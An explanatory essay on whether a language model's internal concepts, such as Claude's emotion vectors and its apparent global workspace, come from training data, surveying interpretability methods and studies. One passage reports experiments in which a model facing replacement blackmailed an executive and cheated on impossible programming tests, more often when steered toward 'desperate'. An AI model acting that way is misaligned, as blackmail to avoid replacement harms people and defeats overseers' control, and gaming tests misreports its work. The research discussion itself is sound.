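# Can we tell whether a neural network's internal concepts came from its training data?

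## What an internal concept is, and what "learned from the data" can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their weights from training on text. Researchers who record the activity inside a trained model find patterns in it that behave like concepts. For example, one pattern becomes active when the text is about desperation, and another when it is about France. Researchers in this field, called interpretability, have mostly studied what these patterns do. They also make claims about where the patterns came from, which are harder to check.

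In April 2026, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reported patterns for emotions such as fear and calm inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described them as "largely inherited from training data". In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* reported a small set of patterns that Claude uses for silent reasoning, a sort of internal workspace. According to the paper, nobody designed or programmed this workspace, and it "emerged on its own" during training. The two descriptions seem to give different origins for structures that formed in the same network during the same training. Whether they really conflict depends on what "inherited" and "on its own" mean, and working that out requires a rough understanding of what training does.

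### Training in outline

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind the July statement, describes this vector as a shared memory for all the layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

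Training adjusts the weights to improve these probabilities. Suppose the corpus contains "The capital of France is Paris", and the model has been given the text up to "is". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "Paris", which is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1 and about 0.1 if it was 0.9. An algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, then makes those changes. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. The penalty depends only on the probability of the next token, so no term in it rewards the network for having a concept of France or of anything else.

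A pretrained model continues whatever document it receives. To make it an assistant, developers train it further, in post-training, to produce the replies of a particular character, such as Anthropic's Claude. Post-training also uses data, such as example conversations or ratings of replies, which is easy to overlook when people talk about "the training data".

People therefore design the procedure but not its result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms behind a model's capabilities, and almost never do. Training a network to predict text can produce concepts because they help it predict. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the April statement, points out that a desperate character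 in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a network that tracks the character's state will predict the next sentence better.

### Finding a concept and testing it

An internal concept is a pattern in a network's activity that tracks some idea across many contexts and changes the network's behaviour when altered. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adopts a similar definition of a "feature" as a geometric structure in the space of activity that both predicts a concept and affects it causally. The pattern is seldom a single neuron, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in the activity vector. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, but some have been shown not to. Even when a concept does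 correspond to a direction, that direction may be only one of several structures that carry it.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average. Sofroniew and colleagues drew up a list of 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each emotion, twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They fed the stories back in and recorded the activity from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for desperation is then

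v(desperate) = average activity over the desperate stories − average activity across all the emotions.

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories. The researchers also removed from the vectors the main directions along which activity varies in emotionally neutral text.

Another way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a label from the network's activity, such as whether a sentence is about deceit. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the activity. But a flexible enough probe can succeed by picking up accidental correlations. Barez and colleagues describe a check, proposed by Hewitt and Liang, that compares the probe's performance on the real labels with that of the same kind of probe trained on random labels. Even a probe that passes this check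 shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

Averaging and probing both begin with a concept that the researcher has in mind, and so a search with 171 human emotion words can only return patterns for human emotion words. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, which takes an activity vector h, rewrites it as a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and reconstructs h from z. Its training minimises

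‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that reconstructs the vector. The first term punishes poor reconstruction, and the second, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, punishes using many entries at once. What comes out is a dictionary of directions, few of them active on any given token. A person or another model then inspects the text on which each direction is most active and gives it a name. The names are guesses, and some of the directions turn out to have no causal role.

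All three methods therefore need a further test of whether the model uses the direction they find, and the usual test is steering. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's internal activity as it runs, replacing h with h + αv, and watches the output. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with their "blissful" vector while the model read descriptions of things it might do, and its preference for them rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which turns pairwise choices into ratings. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303 points. This is good evidence that the patterns influence stated preferences, but weaker evidence of how they do so, because an added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, as Barez and colleagues caution.

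Steering also cannot show where a concept came from. If one network learned its concepts from novels and an engineer copied its weights into a second network by hand, both networks would respond identically to every steering experiment.

### Four claims about origin

"The concept was learned from the data" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

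A dependence claim is the claim that the network would not have a concept if certain documents had been left out of its training data. It must specify which documents, because everything in a trained network depends on the data as a whole. With no training data, the weights would stay at their random starting values and the network would have no concepts worth the name. A claim that a concept depends on the fiction in the data, or on the discussions of deceit, could turn out to be false.

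A description claim says that some of the text in the corpus names the concept or talks about it. We can check this by reading the corpus, without training anything. Description neither implies dependence nor follows from it. A corpus that includes grammar textbooks describes nouns and verbs, yet a network trained without the textbooks would almost certainly still separate nouns from verbs, because every ordinary sentence carries the evidence. Conversely, language models keep count of the characters in a line of text. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the count helps to predict where the line will break. No document has to mention line length for a model to learn this. The corpus only has to contain text with regular line breaks, and without such text the count wouldn't help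 with prediction.

A network's ability can depend on how its training data are arranged, even when nothing in the data describes that ability. One example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. In controlled experiments from 2022, summarised by Barez and colleagues, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic sequences, none of which described in-context learning. The networks developed the ability only when items recurred in bursts and the data included a long tail of rare classes. When the same content was spread evenly, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead.

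A stage claim is about when a concept appeared, either by the end of pretraining or only in post-training. Anthropic places both of its findings in the first group, writing that the emotion patterns are "inherited from pretraining" and reporting in July that the workspace is also present in the pretrained model. But "inherited from pretraining" and "inherited from training data" are different claims, although the April text uses both. Pretraining combines a corpus, an objective, an architecture and a set of random starting weights, so knowing that a concept was there after pretraining doesn't tell us which of them it came from. It should also be clear whether a stage claim is about a pattern's existence or its use. For example, post-training changed when an existing pattern for "dangerous" becomes active. When a user mentions a dangerous dose of medicine without seeing the danger, the pattern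 becomes active in the pretrained model only once the model starts to write its reply. In the post-trained model, Anthropic found it active while the model was still reading the message.

Finally, a bias claim attributes the form of the concept to inductive bias, meaning what a network tends to learn because of its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, regardless of the data. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a mathematical function inside certain blocks of a transformer acts on each neuron separately, which sets single neurons apart and makes them reasonable places to look for a concept. Nothing sets apart individual positions in the running vector between the layers, so a concept may lie along any direction in it. The corpus is the same in both places, so the difference in form comes from the architecture. One would test a bias claim by holding the data fixed and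 varying the architecture, starting weights or training procedure.

A concept can reflect the bias of the training procedure and still depend on the data. Networks trained by gradient descent learn simple statistics of their data, such as how often a word occurs, before more complicated ones. Any early pattern in the network therefore depends partly on the procedure, which leads the network to learn simple statistics first, and partly on the corpus, which determines what those statistics are.

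### What "nobody designed it" leaves open

Anthropic's July statement that it did not design the workspace excludes little. According to Sharkey and colleagues, learned capabilities are normally not designed. No engineer wrote in the emotion patterns or the model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, either. Because the same is true of nearly everything in the network, the statement cannot help us distinguish the parts that came from the data from any that did not.

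The same goes for the slightly stronger statement that the workspace was not a training target. Dehaene and colleagues, two of whom are neuroscientists who developed the theory of a global workspace in the brain, stress that the model's architecture contains no separate workspace and that training "does not explicitly promote its emergence". They are correct, but pretraining doesn't explicitly promote any internal concept, since the penalty depends only on predicted tokens. Anthropic's guess is that the workspace arose because it was a useful way to organise computation. In pretraining, that can only mean useful for predicting that corpus. If the guess is right, a sufficiently different corpus might have made the workspace useless, in which case the workspace does depend on the data.

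A result can be deliberately designed and still come from the data. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct. Afterwards, the patterns for "honest" and "integrity" became active during tasks even when no one interrupted. The developers wanted an effect of this kind and got it by choosing the training text.

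### An effect without a share

For many concepts, there is no answer to how much comes from the data and how much comes from the design of the network. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how well a pattern tracks deceit and how strongly steering with it changes the model's answers. Researchers train networks of two designs, A and B, with and without a set of documents about deceit. They average the score over several runs of each combination.

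| | Documents included | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Design B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removing the documents lowers the score by 0.7 in design A and doesn't change it in design B. Both results are definite causal effects that an experiment can measure, even though the second is zero.

Of the network's score of 0.8, 0.1 is background, which leaves 0.7 to divide between the documents and the design. Removing the documents loses all of the 0.7, and so does keeping them but switching to design B. If we credit each factor with the drop in score that its removal causes, the credits add up to 1.4, twice the amount available. We could instead start from the bottom right of the table and add the factors one at a time. Whichever factor we add first changes nothing, and the second then adds the whole 0.7. Averaging over the two orders, as the method called Shapley values does,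 gives each factor 0.35. But any two causes that work only in combination would get the same even split, so the 50 per cent comes from the rule for dividing credit and isn't a finding about the network.

Some tables allow the gain to be divided between the documents and the design. If the top row were 0.8 and 0.5 and the bottom row 0.4 and 0.1, the documents would add 0.3 in either design, and design A would add 0.4 with or without the documents. The two effects would sum to the total gain of 0.7, so one could fairly credit three sevenths of it to the documents.

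The debate over heredity and environment raised this general point long ago. Lewontin (2006), a reprint of the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1974 article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, compares two pairs of workmen. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each laid. But when one man prepares the mortar for the other to build with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing sensible about who contributed more. Genes and environment are like the second pair, so we can't say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes. Instead of dividing the outcome into shares, Lewontin recommends the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The small table above is a norm of reaction for a concept.

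Biologists had tried to save the question by asking it about populations instead of individuals, as in how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes. That question has an answer, but Lewontin showed that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common. The same is true of the deceit example. Suppose we survey many networks, nine out of ten have design A, and half of each design were trained on the documents. The standard calculation then attributes about 82 per cent of the variation in scores to the documents, 9 per cent to the design, and the rest to their interaction. If instead half the networks have design A and nine out of ten of each design were trained on the documents, the figures for documents and design swap, even though the table of causes is the same in both surveys.

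Philosophers of biology still argue about the population question. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, grants that one factor may well explain more of the variation in a population than another, but reports wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case. In another paper, Northcott argues that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring causal strength. Claims about origin usually concern a single case, because people ask about Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than a population of possible Claudes.

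"Largely inherited from training data" can therefore mean several things. It may mean that most of the 171 emotion patterns were in place before post-training, or that the patterns formed during pretraining and only their use changed later. Both claims can be tested. It may also mean that the data contributed more than the network's design, but that comparison is well defined only where the two contribute independently, as in the table with 0.8 and 0.5. A workspace that "emerged on its own" may still depend on particular features of the corpus, as in-context learning did in the experiments of Chan and colleagues.

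## The case that a model's concepts are inherited from human writing

During pretraining, a network learns to predict text that is mostly human writing, and keeping track of what characters feel should help it do so. When researchers find patterns for guilt, fear and joy inside the network, arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, the natural explanation is that it learned them from that writing.

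Post-training then teaches the network to play a character, the assistant. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should respond in every situation, and Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people. On this account, the network had already learned a pattern for desperation before post-training because it helped predict what desperate people say and do, and Claude reuses that pattern when it plays an assistant under pressure.

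No part of this argument would be enough by itself. A network might predict human text by cruder means, without emotion concepts, and a likeness to human emotion might have some other cause. The case is strong because the network was trained on human writing, there is reason to think emotion concepts help predict that writing, and the network's concepts resemble human ones in the way one would then expect.

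### A premise that both sides accept

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, spoke at the Vatican launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, published on 25 May 2026. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that AI models are grown "on an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech" rather than engineered like bridges, and that they are "made from us, from our words". Olah also said that researchers keep finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and admitted to not knowing what this means.

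Two days later, the technology news site The Register published a scathing opinion piece, *Anthropic co-founder hallucinates ghost in the machine* (Claburn, 2026). Claburn agrees that the systems are made from our words, and adds that this is why Anthropic and its rivals face more than 100 lawsuits, but rejects nearly everything else. Claburn argues that models do not grow, that the companies took the text without consent rather than inheriting it, and that the obscurity of training hides no "spark". Claburn also blames the companies for some of the mystery, because they do not disclose where their training data came from.

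The encyclical's view on feelings is closer to Claburn's. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder says AI models show signs of introspection* quotes passages in which the Pope writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and do not feel joy or pain. Yet the encyclical also describes them as more "cultivated" than "built", a metaphor that The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* attributes to Olah.

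Olah and Claburn agree about where the models' concepts came from but disagree about what follows. The sceptics rightly point out that we would expect a network trained on descriptions of grief to develop a pattern for grief whether or not it feels anything, so the pattern is weak evidence of feeling. But this argument works only if the pattern did come from the descriptions, so the sceptics rely on the claim about origin roughly as much as Olah does.

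### What the emotion study found

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's emotion study. Claude wrote the stories used to produce the study's 171 emotion vectors. It was told never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so that the vectors would capture the concept rather than the word. A desperate character, for example, might go through the recycling bin at night.

Some of the tests measure more than a response to vocabulary. In one, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changed between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activity along the "afraid" vector increased and activity along the "calm" vector fell. Since the rest of the wording stayed the same, the pattern must depend on what the dose means.

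The patterns also apply to speakers other than Claude. When Anthropic extracted emotion vectors from dialogues, the vectors for the assistant's emotions while the assistant spoke closely resembled those for the human's emotions while the human spoke. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. We would expect this if the network had learned to model people in general and later applied what it learned to the assistant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because post-training data also contain human speakers and stories.

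In one steering experiment, an early version of the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly boosted. When the model cheated, its written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of emotion.

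These experiments show that the vectors affect behaviour in ways that make sense for human emotions. The results would have been the same wherever the vectors came from, as with the copied weights in the earlier example. Anthropic's evidence about their origin comes from a comparison with the model before post-training and from the resemblance to human emotion.

### The comparison with the base model

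Anthropic gave the same prompts to the pretrained (base) model and the post-trained one. Some prompts were neutral and others were emotionally challenging, such as a message from a user who has dropped friends and family in favour of the chatbot. Just before each reply, the researchers measured how closely the model's activity aligned with each of the 171 vectors.

The two models' profiles correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the challenging ones. The researchers also subtracted the base readings from the post-trained readings to see what post-training had changed. These shifts were similar for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic".

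In the paper, Anthropic calls the similarity between the models "consistent with" the representations being inherited from pretraining, but in its summary for general readers, it says outright that they "are inherited from pretraining". The paper's more cautious wording is the right one.

The comparison can support only a claim about the stage of training at which the emotion concepts arose. A high correlation counts against the idea that post-training created them. But even a perfect correlation would fit a network that learned them from novels, one that learned them from newspapers, and one whose architecture favours a good–bad axis whatever text it is trained on.

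Besides human writing about humans, the base model's pretraining corpus probably contained text about AI assistants like Anthropic's, or written by them. When asked how it felt about being deprecated by Anthropic, the model described itself as an AI assistant created "to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Anthropic uses that phrase for its assistants, and the question had mentioned the company but not the phrase. Some of what the base model had learned about how an assistant reacts may have come from such text.

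There is also a technical difficulty. Anthropic used the same vectors on both models and assumed that they keep their meaning through post-training. To see why this matters, write a model's activity on a prompt as m + d, where m is its average over all the prompts and d is whatever is particular to this one. Apart from a scaling factor, the reading for emotion i is

vᵢ·m + vᵢ·d,

where vᵢ is the vector for that emotion. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so m may hardly change. If so, the first term is nearly the same in both models and makes their profiles correlate, even if the two respond to individual prompts quite differently. The vectors needn't stand for emotions for this to happen. With 171 random directions, the readings would correlate too.

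The figure of 0.90 has a similar alternative explanation. If post-training adds roughly the same vector c to the activity on every prompt, each reading changes by about vᵢ·c on both neutral and challenging prompts, whatever vᵢ represents. Anthropic's interpretation is similar, that post-training applied a "consistent, context-independent transformation". This describes what post-training did but gives no evidence about where the concepts came from.

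Evidence that averages can have this effect comes from Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, a study of Google's openly available Gemma 2 models. The models come in three sizes, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. When Hollowell applied one set of emotion vectors to both versions, the profiles correlated at between .997 and .999. Subtracting each model's average activity first changed the picture:

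| Gemma 2 model | Correlation, original readings | Correlation after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | .997 | .833 |
| 9B | .999 | −.121 |
| 27B | .999 | .954 |

At the middle size the agreement vanished, although a few highly variable dimensions caused this. Hollowell used different prompts from Anthropic's and did not clean the vectors in the same way, so we cannot tell from the table how much of Anthropic's 0.83 came from the average. The table does show that a high correlation of this kind is hard to interpret on its own. It would help to repeat Anthropic's comparison with the average removed and with random vectors as a control.

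### Extracting the vectors again

Extracting the vectors separately from each model is a better way to check whether the concepts predate post-training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, did this for the base version of the largest Gemma 2 model, using newly generated stories that followed Anthropic's design. The emotions formed similar families, and the main axis of variation again ran from unpleasant to pleasant. Assistant training could not have produced this structure, because the base model had not had any.

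The later study extended the method to all six models. For each one, Hollowell computed how similar every emotion vector was to every other, then compared the tables of similarities. Agreement between the base and tuned versions was above .99 on a scale where 1 means identical. So for Gemma, the arrangement of the emotions was largely in place before tuning. This supports the stage claim more directly than Anthropic's correlations do, though in a different family of models.

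Some of the agreement may come from the stories rather than the networks, because all six models were given the same stories. Hollowell split the story topics in half and tried to match each emotion across the halves. Word counts alone gave the right match about 88 per cent of the time. Two networks that registered little more than vocabulary might therefore agree fairly well.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also compared base and tuned models, and found larger changes. It measured how tightly the patterns for each emotion cluster and how well they separate from those for other emotions. Tuning roughly doubled the score in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from .044 to .091, but cut it by more than half in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, from .089 to .038. The paper concludes that tuning teaches the Llama model to organise emotions it could already detect. Pretraining may therefore account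 for a network's ability to detect an emotion more than for how it arranges emotions, and the answer may differ between families of models.

### The resemblance to human emotion

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to intense). Anthropic found the directions along which its 171 emotion vectors vary most and compared them with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The main direction correlated with valence at 0.81, and the next with arousal at 0.66. Anthropic thinks these parallels probably reflect human emotional structure in the training text. It does not find them very surprising and expects similar results from much simpler language technology.

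The words in a story can indicate its emotion even when none of them names it. Static word embeddings, an older technique, give each word one fixed vector based on the words that usually appear near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order. The stories covered twelve emotions and came from another team that had used Anthropic's prompt, which bans naming the emotion. The averages identified the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. A story about desperation contains words such as "arrested" and "lawyer" even if it never contains "desperate".

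This result strengthens the case that the resemblance comes from text, because a quite different learning procedure finds much of the same structure. But it weakens the explanation that the network had to model people's states, since averaged word vectors don't model people. It also casts doubt on the idea that the structure must come from fiction and dialogue, because one set of embeddings came from Wikipedia and newswire, and another from Google News.

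Hollowell found a similar division inside Gemma. Vectors built from the model's token embeddings, before the first layer, correlated with human valence ratings at about .5. For arousal, the correlation was below .2 at that stage and rose to between .36 and .67 only in the later layers. Perhaps word associations are enough to determine valence while arousal depends on the situation, but Hollowell's tests could not settle that.

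Barenholtz points out that word averages cannot test the scenarios in Anthropic's study where only a number changes, and that they do not address the steering results. Those results are better evidence of a concept in the full sense, so an inheritance claim most needs to explain their origin.

The resemblance also has limits. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, whereas Claude's representations are consistent and discrete. This is a much weaker objection to inheritance from writing than to equating Claude's representations with human emotions, because a network that learned about fear from text should represent it as people write about it, not as it occurs in neurons. Some of the uniformity may also come from the method, which averages many stories into a single vector for each emotion word.

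### A version of the claim that could be false

If Anthropic had found no emotion patterns in Claude, or had found some arranged along axes that no psychologist would recognise, Olah could still have said that the model was made from our words. That is true of any network trained on human text, whatever its concepts are like, so finding human-like concepts does not confirm it. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely under that claim than under some rival.

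Testing the claim requires a prediction about how a specific property of the concept changes with a specific property of the text. For example, someone might claim that the "afraid" vector responds to a dangerous dose because the corpus contains stories in which people come to harm. Someone else might argue that medical reference works are enough to produce this response. Researchers can test these explanations by removing the stories from the corpus, training a new network, and checking whether its "afraid" vector still responds to a dangerous dose.

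Another test is to train one network on ordinary documents and a second on the same documents with the words in each shuffled. Shuffling would keep most of the associations between words but remove the events and the speakers. If those associations are enough for valence, both networks should separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. If the response to a dangerous dose requires connected text, only the first network should show it. That result would not prove that the response depends on the characters in the documents, because shuffling also destroys grammar and argument.

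Anthropic suggests, more narrowly, that adding examples of resilience and composure to the pretraining data could influence the model's emotional representations "at their source". This goes further than the base-model comparison, which did not vary the data. The suggestion could be wrong, since two networks trained on corpora that differed only in those examples might react to failing software tests in the same way. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on Claude, and they cannot check how many such examples its training data already contain while the data remain undisclosed.

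## The case that some structure arises without being described in the data

A network could learn about fear from text because people write about fear at length. Other structures are harder to explain this way. Predicting data well sometimes requires a calculation that no document describes, and training can produce the machinery for that calculation because it improves prediction. The best evidence comes from small networks whose algorithms researchers have worked out in detail. Researchers disagree about whether the same explanation fits Anthropic's workspace or the ability of some models to detect tampering with their own activity.

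### A network that learned to add on a clock

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock, because 16 − 12 = 4. The network received two numbers, each as an arbitrary symbol, and had to predict their sum on a 113-hour clock. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nothing in the data stated that 5 comes after 4 or described circles or angles.

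At first the network memorised the training sums and failed on nearly all the others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. The researchers examined its internal workings and found that it placed the numbers around circles and added them by rotation.

The 12-hour clock gives tidier figures than the 113-hour one. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 lies at 270° and 7 at 210°. The network's input weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle:

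9 → (0, −1)
7 → (−0.87, −0.5)

The middle of the network then combines the two pairs in accordance with a standard identity of trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5
sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 120°, the position of 4 o'clock. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c). The score is 1 for 4 o'clock, 0.87 for its neighbours 3 and 5, and −1 for 10, on the opposite side.

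With 113 hours on the dial, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, barely less than its own score of 1. The network separates them more clearly by using several circles that turn at different speeds. If the 12-hour clock had a second circle turning five times as fast, the neighbours would score −0.87 on it. Across both circles, the right answer would total 2 and no wrong answer would total more than 1. The main network in the study used five circles. Deleting the parts of its activity that matched these circles ruined its performance, while deleting the rest did not.

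Here we can rule out that the training data described the algorithm, because we can list everything the network saw. But the algorithm still depends on the data. Rotation works because the sums follow a regular pattern. If the answers had been random numbers, the network could only have memorised them.

The network had already memorised its training sums by the time it learned the rotation algorithm, so it had little left to gain in accuracy on them. However, the training procedure included weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, and rotation gives the right answers with smaller weights than a memorised table needs. The training procedure therefore helped to select the algorithm. The architecture did too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and obtained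 networks that solved the same problem by a different method.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) cites a language model that Karvonen trained on chess games in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The notation lists moves and never shows the position, yet the network developed an internal map of the board and an estimate of how strong the players were. These help it predict the next move, but they still depend on the games in the training data, since they would not help a network trained on recipes.

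### Rules that no single example states

The addition network started from random weights, whereas Treutlein, Choi and colleagues studied pretrained models in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337". Each example gave one distance and none named the place, but together the distances identified it as Paris. Afterwards the model could name the city, its country and a common food there, without being given any of the distances again or writing out its reasoning.

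In another task, the model received the results of single coin tosses and had to classify the coin as biased or fair, which required combining more than 100 examples. In a third, it received pairs of x and f(x) for a hidden function such as 3x + 2, and could then write the function as code or calculate its inverse. Fine-tuning on the examples worked much better than putting them all in a prompt.

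But the ability was unreliable. The model never defined some of the functions correctly, and models were much better at predicting further examples than at stating the rule. In a check posted in the discussion of the paper, a model's success at extending a function to unfamiliar inputs had a correlation of only about 0.16 with its success at defining the function. We would expect a stronger correlation if the model predicted the numbers by working out the rule and then applying it.

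We know that the fine-tuning data did not state the rules, because the researchers wrote the data, but we don't have the same assurance about the pretraining data. One reader of the paper argued that nearly everything was in place before fine-tuning began. On this account, GPT-3.5 could already discuss the function x − 176 if someone typed it. Fine-tuning then made thousands of small adjustments that strengthened the connection between the label "f" and that existing concept until the label activated it. Pretraining would then explain why the model could put the concept into words.

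Treutlein and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and designed a task without names to test it. Each prompt used one of two functions, chosen at random, and nothing in it referred to either. The model did poorly, but in multiple-choice questions it still picked out the right functions more often than chance. This shows that a variable name isn't essential, but the model may not have formed a new concept. As the researchers acknowledge, fine-tuning could have connected an existing one to the format of the prompt.

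Later work extended the finding to a model's own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism and found that a single behaviour-specific vector could capture the effect. This fits quite well with the idea of a new connection to an old concept.

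So these experiments establish less about concepts than the addition network does, but they do show that a model can learn a fact from its training data that no document states. A search of the fine-tuning data for the word "Paris" as the name of City 50337 would find nothing, even though the model's belief came from that data. Treutlein and colleagues cared about this because a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may leave enough hints for a model to work it out.

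### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's claim that language models have a global workspace is much broader and concerns a much larger network. It rests on the Jacobian lens, a method that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced.

Take the model's activity vector at some middle layer and nudge it slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the model's final vector, both at the current token and at later ones, and this changes which words the model is likely to say. For small nudges, the size of the shift is proportional to the size of the nudge, so a matrix of numbers, the Jacobian, can record the relationship. The researchers computed this matrix on a thousand prompts similar to pretraining text and took the average:

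J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(middle layer, token t),

where h is the activity vector and the average covers every token t, every token t′ from t onwards, and every prompt. To read a particular activity vector, they multiply it by J and then by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes connections that hold only in one unusual context.

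When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, choosing the substitute at random. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed to match the substitute 70 per cent of the time.

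The words that the lens finds make up only a small part of the model's activity. In a related experiment, the researchers built a vector for each unspoken intermediate without using the lens, then split it into a small part made of lens directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the substitute concept from reappearing in the lens directions.

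Much of the model's work does not use these directions. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers call the directions a workspace because the model uses them for deliberate tasks, such as naming the author, while routine processing goes on without them.

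### Why a workspace might arise

The claim that the workspace emerged in training rests on the fact that nobody designed it or trained the network to have it, which is true of nearly everything in the network, and on its presence in the pretrained model. Anthropic's researchers also give a reason to expect a workspace, which is that a shared format lets one part of the network write down an intermediate result once for many other parts to read. They reported that the same swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. The sharing is far from complete, since a swap of normal strength succeeded in only 76 of a wider set of 192 tests.

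Dehaene and Naccache think the structure appears because it is useful for flexible planning. They suggest that brains and networks may converge on it whenever they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing.

An argument from convergence is weaker when the things that converge are not independent. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, since their common ancestor had no such eye. Claude is not independent of humans in that way, because it learned to predict text produced by human brains, which have workspaces according to Dehaene and Naccache's theory. Text that people wrote by holding one thought in mind and working from it may be easiest to predict for a network that does something similar. If so, the workspace would be useful, and nobody would have had to design it or describe it in a document, but it would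 still be a sort of inheritance from human writing.

Claude's training data very probably includes articles on global workspace theory, but they are a poor explanation of how its layers are organised. A network could describe the theory perfectly without being organised that way, just as it can describe a kidney without being built like one. Text about minds more easily explains what a model says about itself than how it computes.

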